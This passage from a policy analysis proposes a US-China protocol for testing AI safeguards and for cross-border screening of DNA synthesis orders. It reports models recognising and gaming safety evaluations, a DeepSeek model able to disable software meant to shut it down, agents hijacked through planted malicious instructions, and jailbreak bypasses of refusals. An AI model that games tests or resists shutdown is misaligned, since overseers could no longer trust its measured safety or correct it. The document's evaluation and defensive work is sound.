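A Chinese institute could not easily measure the capabilities of a closed American model, because it would normally have access only through the public service, where refusals hide what the model can do. American testers can measure both capabilities and safeguards in most leading Chinese models, because the weights are public. In April 2026, for example, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Beijing might therefore ask for American developers' own capability results as part of any exchange.

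### A protocol in six steps

The two governments would first agree on what counts as dangerous help. "Biology" is too broad, and a detailed list of techniques would reveal too much, so they might settle on something like practical help with producing a known pathogen. Cyber attacks are harder to define, because the person looking for a flaw in a program may be its owner. CAISI gave each of its 30 cyber requests an openly malicious purpose. This makes the answers easier to score but leaves out ambiguous requests, which developers find hardest to handle.

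Each country would then write its own questions and not share the sensitive ones with other countries. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, suggests sorting information from biology tests into public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute recommends withholding details that could enable misuse or undermine the test. Secrecy protects the test because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to refuse those and little else.

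Secret questions also make it hard to tell whether two institutes are measuring the same thing. To check, both could run a shared set of public, harmless questions on the same open-weight model. If their scores on the shared set match, a large gap between their scores on the secret sets probably comes from differences in the questions. Each institute could also send the other a cryptographic commitment to its secret questions, like the ones Harack and colleagues propose for training data, so that neither could change its questions after seeing the results.

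The third step is to standardise scoring and testing effort. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 20 per cent of attempts at a certain request. An institute that reports the average will record 20 per cent. One that asks ten times, and records a failure if the model gives dangerous help even once, has an 89 per cent chance of recording a failure. The institutes would also have to agree on how to score partial answers, how skilled the testers should be and how long they may try. They should include harmless requests too, or a developer could get a perfect score by making its model refuse everything.

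Next, each institute would run the tests on its own computers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and checked its set-up by reproducing scores that the developer, Z.ai, had reported on two public tests. An institute testing a closed model would have to use the company's service.

The institutes would then exchange results. One page per model might be enough, listing the version, date, language, threat category, number of attempts and how many produced full or partial help. It would leave out the prompts and answers, because even friendly institutes have secrets to protect. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with their partners, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

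Finally, institutes would retest after every major update, and occasionally without warning, because a company can change a model on its own servers overnight. Old results can also be unfair to a developer that has improved. In October 2026 a Chinese safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model could still disable software meant to shut it down, though that is a separate problem from misuse. Institutes should keep some questions the same to compare versions and replace the rest before developers learn them.

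### What friendly governments learned by testing together

Institutes from nine countries and the European Union already cooperate on testing. In November 2024 they formed what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member.

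The network has published three joint exercises. The first, a pilot in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on topics such as academic knowledge and did not deal with misuse. The second tested safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute sent two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 requests in each language. The requests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions.

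People who knew the languages judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The report does not identify which model received which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to override instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of those attempts acceptably. A US-China protocol should therefore test every model in both English and Chinese.

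A third model also graded the answers, and its mistakes matter for any automated protocol. People disagreed with its grades in 18.9 per cent of Japanese cases and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin ones. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content.

The third exercise, whose results the network released in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak private information. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. These rates are much lower than in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different. The agents also failed some harmless tasks because they could not use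 the tools, and the testers counted some of those failures against them.

Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the cyber part, which measured hacking ability. They gave two open-weight models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate most. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect. More randomness in the answers made one model worse but did not affect the other.

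In the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but failed them on others, so trying each puzzle only once would have produced a different list of solved puzzles almost every time the test was run. Five attempts at each puzzle removed most of the avoidable uncertainty, and another five removed little more. A protocol can therefore leave some details open, but it has to specify the tasks, the randomness and the number of attempts.

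None of the three exercises covered biology, so the network has published no joint results on biological threats, where secrecy matters most. The United States did not take part in the second or third exercise, although the third used software for hacking tests that CAISI had adapted. CAISI has since hosted a meeting of the network in San Diego and promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions (CAISI, 2026).

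The exercises also relied on more trust than the United States and China have in each other. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks on fraud and checked answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute in that position has to trust the others' account of the results. American and Chinese institutes would each need to be able to run the whole test.

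China could use the network's methods without joining it. The members presented their first guidance for outside testers at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep records.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

The Center for a New American Security (2026) counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models published between January 2025 and August 2026. Knight and Singer cite the wide gap between the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1-0528 and those of American models, a finding from the 2025 report on DeepSeek.

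That report also found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American models to follow malicious instructions. Knight and Singer repeat this figure without explaining that the instructions were "designed to derail them from user tasks" (Axios, *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025), which makes it easy to misread. The figure measures how easily an outsider can hijack an agent working for somebody else, not how readily the model helps a user who is planning an attack.

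The results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, were more mixed. CAISI found that the model refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known methods to bypass its safeguards. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to build working attacks on a browser component. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored the biology answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so this result does not measure uplift.

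GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks SaferAI gave it. This looks worse than CAISI's result, but the two organisations used different tests, and the type of test can make a large difference. In CAISI's own cyber tests, the same model refused most single requests but none of the longer tasks.

The comparison with American models also depends on how people use each model. CAISI left the American companies' filters on and ran the Chinese models without any, as a user who downloaded them would run them. It did not test Z.ai's own online service, where the results might differ. Part of the gap therefore comes from the decision to publish the weights, and part from how well each company trained its model to refuse.

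In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment included no biology results.

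Small differences between such scores mean little. On the same test of building browser attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent in its own report and 24 per cent in the joint report two weeks later. Scores from an American and a Chinese institute could easily differ by more than that even if both were honest.

Slow publication can be a bigger obstacle than testing. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings sat unused inside the government. He added that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from the British institute.

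Beijing also has reasons to doubt the American findings. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The Center for a New American Security's commentary cites CAISI's findings and urges the United States to "go on offense" against Chinese developers. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a bad score would become an argument for sanctions.

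But Chinese testers find similar faults. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, reported that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese model rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to provoke it, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A shared protocol would let an institute like CAICT check an American finding on the same published weights. This would be more useful to both governments than arguing about CAISI's motives.

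### None in 300

Suppose an institute makes 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and all of them fail. The true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. The chance that all 300 attempts fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. This value is the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one success. When a large number of attempts all fail, dividing 3 by that number gives nearly the same bound.

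An attacker who keeps trying may succeed even if only 1 per cent of attempts work. The table shows the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts if the true success rate were as high as the bound.

| Attempts by testers, none successful | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
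| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The attempts also have to be independent. If testers ask 30 questions in ten slightly different ways each, they have made 300 attempts, but a model that refuses one version of a question will probably refuse the others too. The 300 attempts may then provide little more evidence than 30 would.

The bound covers only the kinds of attempts the testers made. If they asked single questions in English, it does not cover long conversations in Chinese. It also does not cover methods invented after the tests. No number of attempts removes this limit, although testers can reduce it by varying their methods and paying skilled people to look for new ones.

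A safeguard that fails half the time has only about a one in 1,000 chance of holding through ten independent attempts. A government can therefore discover with little testing that a rival's model has almost no protection, but it would need extensive testing to show that the protection is very good.

### When the tested model is not the one in use

Outsiders cannot test models that companies use only internally, that belong to armed forces, or that access rules bar foreigners from using. Under the limits that the US government placed on Mythos 5 in July 2026, a Chinese institute could have tested the public version, which had extra safeguards, but not the stronger version that approved Americans could use.

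A developer could also show testers a safer version than the one it sells. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory tests and cut emissions during them. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads and found that one model emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

AI testers could buy access through ordinary accounts to check whether safeguards work as well when the company doesn't know about the test. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 6 of 300 attempts when the company knows about the test, and in 30 of 300 when it doesn't. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but something innocent might, such as an update between the two tests. The testers would therefore need to record dates and repeat the comparison.

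Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. The two governments could ask their companies to tolerate tests by the other side's institute. But a company that knows which accounts belong to the institute can treat them differently, and without that knowledge it can't easily tell a tester from a criminal. To address this, the institute could disclose its accounts after testing, and the company could then restore any it had closed.

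Some models behave differently when tested, even though nobody at the company arranged it. In June 2026, Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

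A model may refuse a harmful request during a test and later help a real attacker. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is. In the network's third exercise, an agent generated false personal data for a fake identity and described the task as a simulation. It might have refused if the request had looked real. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model is just slightly less safe than its score suggests. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools, which make a test harder to recognise.

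### When users can remove the safeguards

Safeguard tests are least informative for open-weight models. CAISI describes its results for these models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them, because it tested only prompting, and users who run a model themselves can remove its refusals. Capability scores are a better guide to the danger of these models, but once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw a model found to have dangerous capabilities.

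Kimi K3's release shows how institutes could test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot put the model into use on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their findings on 23 July, while there was still time to reconsider. An agreement could require such an interval, perhaps of 30 days, during which foreign institutes could test the model through the company's service without seeing the weights. A Chinese company that wins users by publishing weights would lose much less from a month's delay than from not publishing them at all. The company's own government would still have to decide what to do about a bad result.

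### What a rival government could conclude

How useful the tests are depends on what the other government has promised.

| Promise | What outside tests can show |
|---|---|
| Public models refuse agreed kinds of dangerous request | Whether they usually refused on the date of the test |
| Developers fix weaknesses that testers report | Whether a reported weakness remains in the public version |
| Developers test every model before release | Little; a badly protected model suggests poor testing or a decision to ignore it |
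| Companies give risky models only to approved customers | Whether the testers could get access themselves |
| Armed forces do not use AI to develop weapons | Nothing |

A passed test should raise a government's confidence, but by a limited amount. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Beijing makes its companies adopt effective safeguards, and that a Chinese model would have a 90 per cent chance of passing a certain test if Beijing did this and a 30 per cent chance if it did not, because some companies are careful anyway. After one pass, Washington's estimate should rise to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 per cent. After a second pass, by a different company's model, it should be about 69 per cent, and after a third about 87 per cent. If the first model had failed, the estimate should have fallen from 20 to about 3 per cent.

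In the earlier example where attackers look for the least protected industry, a state needed 30 per cent confidence in its rival to adopt safeguards that cost 6, and 70 per cent for safeguards that cost 14. One pass would be enough for the cheaper safeguards, and three for the more expensive ones. Passes by three models from the same company would raise confidence much less, because they would mostly show how careful that company was. Since attackers can choose their model, the institutes should spend much of their time on the developers with the worst reputations, even if better-known developers have more users.

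## Screening DNA orders across borders

Synthesis screening, which checks orders for custom DNA, can stop a dangerous order whichever AI model the attacker used, even an open-weight model without safeguards. It also requires no access to anyone's model. In a joint statement in February 2026, American and Chinese arms control organisations asked governments to make screening mandatory.

### What a supplier checks

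A customer sends the supplier a sequence, a string of letters that specifies a piece of DNA. The supplier's software compares it with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, suppliers compare both the DNA and the protein it would produce. They also check who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate, and whether the stated purpose makes sense. For example, a vaccine institute may have a good reason to order a gene that suppliers should not send to a private address.

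An order can match a dangerous organism's DNA and still be harmless, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's main screening body, have a person read the full list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The reviewer can ask the customer to explain the order. The supplier then ships, delays or refuses it, and may also alert the authorities.

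### Who already screens

Suppliers founded the consortium in 2009. Its members promise to screen both orders and customers. They include two large Chinese companies, GenScript and, since 2017, BGI. The consortium relies on dues and voluntary cooperation, so it can neither compel other companies to screen nor punish those that don't, as ChinaTalk notes.

One of the consortium's practical contributions is a shared database. Governments mostly list dangerous organisms and toxins by name, without specifying which stretches of DNA screening software should look for. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the consortium created a separate body in 2025 to work with outside experts on a list of sequences that every screening system should catch.

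The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, gives suppliers a free, open-source screening tool called the Common Mechanism. Chinese companies and experts have worked with IBBIS. Another free system, SecureDNA, can check an order without revealing the customer's sequence to whoever runs the system. This removes a common objection to foreign involvement, since a drug company's sequences may be its most valuable secrets. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes SecureDNA, argues that free screening may also persuade hesitant governments to regulate, because doing so would no longer put their own companies at a disadvantage.

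In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published an international standard for companies that make synthetic genes, which includes requirements for biosecurity screening. Companies in rival countries can follow it without an agreement between their governments. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends that the United States align its rules with ISO standards.

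Firms with about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity already screen orders, but an attacker needs only one supplier that does not. For example, if there were 100 suppliers and only the ten largest screened, those ten could have 80 per cent of the capacity and still leave 90 suppliers that do not screen. Chinese companies make up about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers, so American rules alone would leave many suppliers uncovered.

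Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening, set a goal in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) that more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it will screen orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Benchtop synthesisers are a separate gap in screening. They make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence unless the machine sends it for checking. ChinaTalk points out that these machines are "not yet magic pathogen printers", but Monrad and colleagues could not find anyone working full-time on securing them.

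### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI design tools can produce proteins that resemble nothing in the databases. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to study whether this would let dangerous proteins through. They published their results in *Science* in October 2025, with co-authors from DNA suppliers, makers of screening software and IBBIS.

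Researchers used freely available design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 legally controlled proteins on computers, but made none of the proteins. They then ran the sequences through four screening tools of the kind suppliers use. The tools often recognised the natural proteins but missed many of the altered ones. One flagged only about 23 per cent of the altered versions, according to Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

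Most of the tools' makers then updated their software, and average detection rose to 72 per cent. This average includes many altered proteins that probably would not work. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the updated tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the proteins that computer predictions rated most likely to keep their function. The remaining 3 per cent matter if any of them work, and predictions cannot establish whether they do.

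How the team handled the discovery may be as useful to governments as the numbers. They borrowed the procedure software companies follow when somebody finds a serious flaw. They told the people who could fix the problem, worked quietly for ten months, and distributed the fix to DNA companies around the world before publishing, as Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes. They left the most sensitive data out of the paper, and IBBIS controls who can see that data.

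Chinese suppliers belong to the consortium that helped with this work, so the fix presumably reached some of them. It protected people in both countries without any government having to negotiate for it, but it would not have helped a company that does not screen orders.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of the four updated tools. Two did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. In a separate laboratory study with harmless proteins, researchers found evidence that the design tools they tried may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes the updated software.

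Wittmann and colleagues nonetheless expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. The likely replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does, whatever it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, which are easier to predict than the more complicated ways in which a pathogen causes disease. Nobody has such a system ready for use. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are improved further, and say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

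### The letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, many scientists, security experts and AI executives published an open letter asking American legislators to make screening mandatory. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once*. Two American think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter.

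The text reprinted in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) asks DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to check each request for dangerous sequences and verify the customer. It also asks suppliers to keep records of orders, including the sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the first check. The signatories wanted Congress to act during its current session and suggested that states consider their own rules based on existing guidelines.

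The letter calls the evidence on present-day biological risk from AI "genuinely mixed" and says that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. The executives could easily support the request because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost. But the suppliers do not seem to mind much, and major American ones have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market.

### The law in December 2026

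The United States has gone furthest, though only for federally funded research. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's executive order. When the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers.

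The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains what approval involves. A supplier must run every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine may run only jobs that the verified software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST will check. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

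Under the previous rules, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes. NIST will now also test suppliers and screening software by trying to get dangerous sequences past them.

Reporting refused orders matters because a refused buyer can otherwise try another supplier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 72 of 100 suppliers would catch a particular dangerous order. A buyer who picks one at random has a 28 per cent chance of getting the DNA. If refusals have no consequences, the buyer has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts at different suppliers. If the first supplier to refuse reports the order and the police stop the buyer, the chance stays at 28 per cent.

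Private companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says he hopes the policy will lead suppliers to screen everybody, but it doesn't make them do so. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy back the older machines but does not require it. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time, with no guarantee of enough money. A bill in each chamber of Congress could extend screening to the whole market, but neither has become law.

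Other governments rely on weaker measures. In October 2024, Britain issued voluntary guidance asking suppliers to screen orders. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and the member governments must approve a final text before the act can take effect.

China has no national requirement to screen DNA orders, but it could probably use Article 63 of its Biosecurity Law to make suppliers do so. Under that article, government departments must monitor people who obtain or make organisms, toxins or equipment that could be used for bioterrorism, and take the necessary preventive measures. ChinaTalk suggests China might find customer checks easier than the United States does, because it already verifies the identity of most of its population.

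International law gives both governments a reason to act. Resolution 1540 requires them to keep biological weapons from non-state actors, and *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention may oblige members to require screening once it is free. But ChinaTalk argues for keeping the subject out of the convention's meetings, where it could become part of the old disputes over inspection. That seems wise, because those meetings have settled little since 2001.

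Trade may spread screening faster than diplomacy does. Hopkins argues that foreign suppliers may adopt it to keep access to American buyers. A Chinese company that wants orders from federally funded American universities will have to meet NIST's standards for those orders. It could still apply looser checks to customers elsewhere, although running two systems might be more trouble.

### Ordering something forbidden

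Outsiders can partly check DNA suppliers' screening without inspecting the companies. With permission from the authorities, a tester orders a sequence that a supplier should stop and sees whether it arrives. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in coordination with the FBI, sent disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The pieces were harmless by themselves, but the result showed that a company's promise to screen is weak evidence that its screening works.

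Test orders are cheap enough to send to every supplier in an industry. Suppose a country has 50 suppliers and five of them do not screen orders. Testing ten at random would miss all five about 31 per cent of the time. Testing all 50 would find any that ship a plainly forbidden order without asking questions, and would still cost far less than inspecting one missile base.

The method works less well across borders. If an American institute places a secret test order with a Chinese supplier, Chinese police might reasonably treat it as a crime or an intelligence operation. A refusal is also ambiguous, because the supplier may have stopped the order only because it came from an unknown foreigner, and might fill the same order for a familiar local customer. The tester also cannot tell whether the supplier reported the attempt unless the local authorities say so.

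Each country could avoid these problems by testing its own suppliers and publishing the share that passed. The other country could contribute some of the test sequences in sealed form, so that the country running the test could not warn its suppliers what to expect. A neutral body such as IBBIS could hold the sequences. The two governments could also compare screening software without ordering any DNA. NIST has already sent makers of screening software a test set without revealing which sequences were dangerous.

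Testing would mostly fail to cover benchtop DNA synthesizers. A tester could buy a new machine and check whether it blocks a forbidden sequence, but this would show little about older machines or ones their owners have altered. A supplier that passes every test could still keep a private list of customers whose orders it never checks.

The two governments would also have to decide what to report. ChinaTalk compares the share of suppliers that have passed an independent check with the share of orders that suppliers screen. The share of suppliers can mislead when many of them are tiny. The share of orders describes the market better, but companies dislike disclosing data on their orders. Information about suspicious customers would be more useful than either measure, since a customer rejected by an American company may try a Chinese one next. It is also the hardest to share, because no government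 likes to reveal potential terrorists in its own country. At first, each country would probably have to deal with its own suspicious customers privately.

### State laboratories and hackers

A government that wants biological weapons can make its own DNA or tell a supplier to fill its orders without question. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy objected to the attention the Microsoft study received, saying that too much focus on software flaws could distract from the larger danger of secret state weapons programmes.

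Endy is right that screening does nothing about those programmes, so it is still necessary to watch states by other means. Screening is still worthwhile because it limits what everyone else can buy. Leaving these programmes out also makes agreement easier, as does the military exemption for AI models.

Screening also misses some attackers who do not work for a state. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001 already had the bacterium in his laboratory. Gronvall points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

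The value of screening to each country therefore depends on how many attackers would need to buy DNA, and nobody knows that number. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience estimates, according to ChinaTalk, that every £1 Britain spends on screening saves £3.50 in expected losses. Any such figure depends on guesses about how often people will attempt attacks. But if this estimate is even roughly right, screening resembles the earlier example in which a state does best to guard its industry whatever its rival does.

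Cyber attacks have no equivalent checkpoint. An attacker who gets working code from a model can use it at once, without ordering anything from a company that might check the order. An agreement on DNA screening would not reduce this danger, so the two governments would still need to deal separately with the models and with the software that criminals attack.
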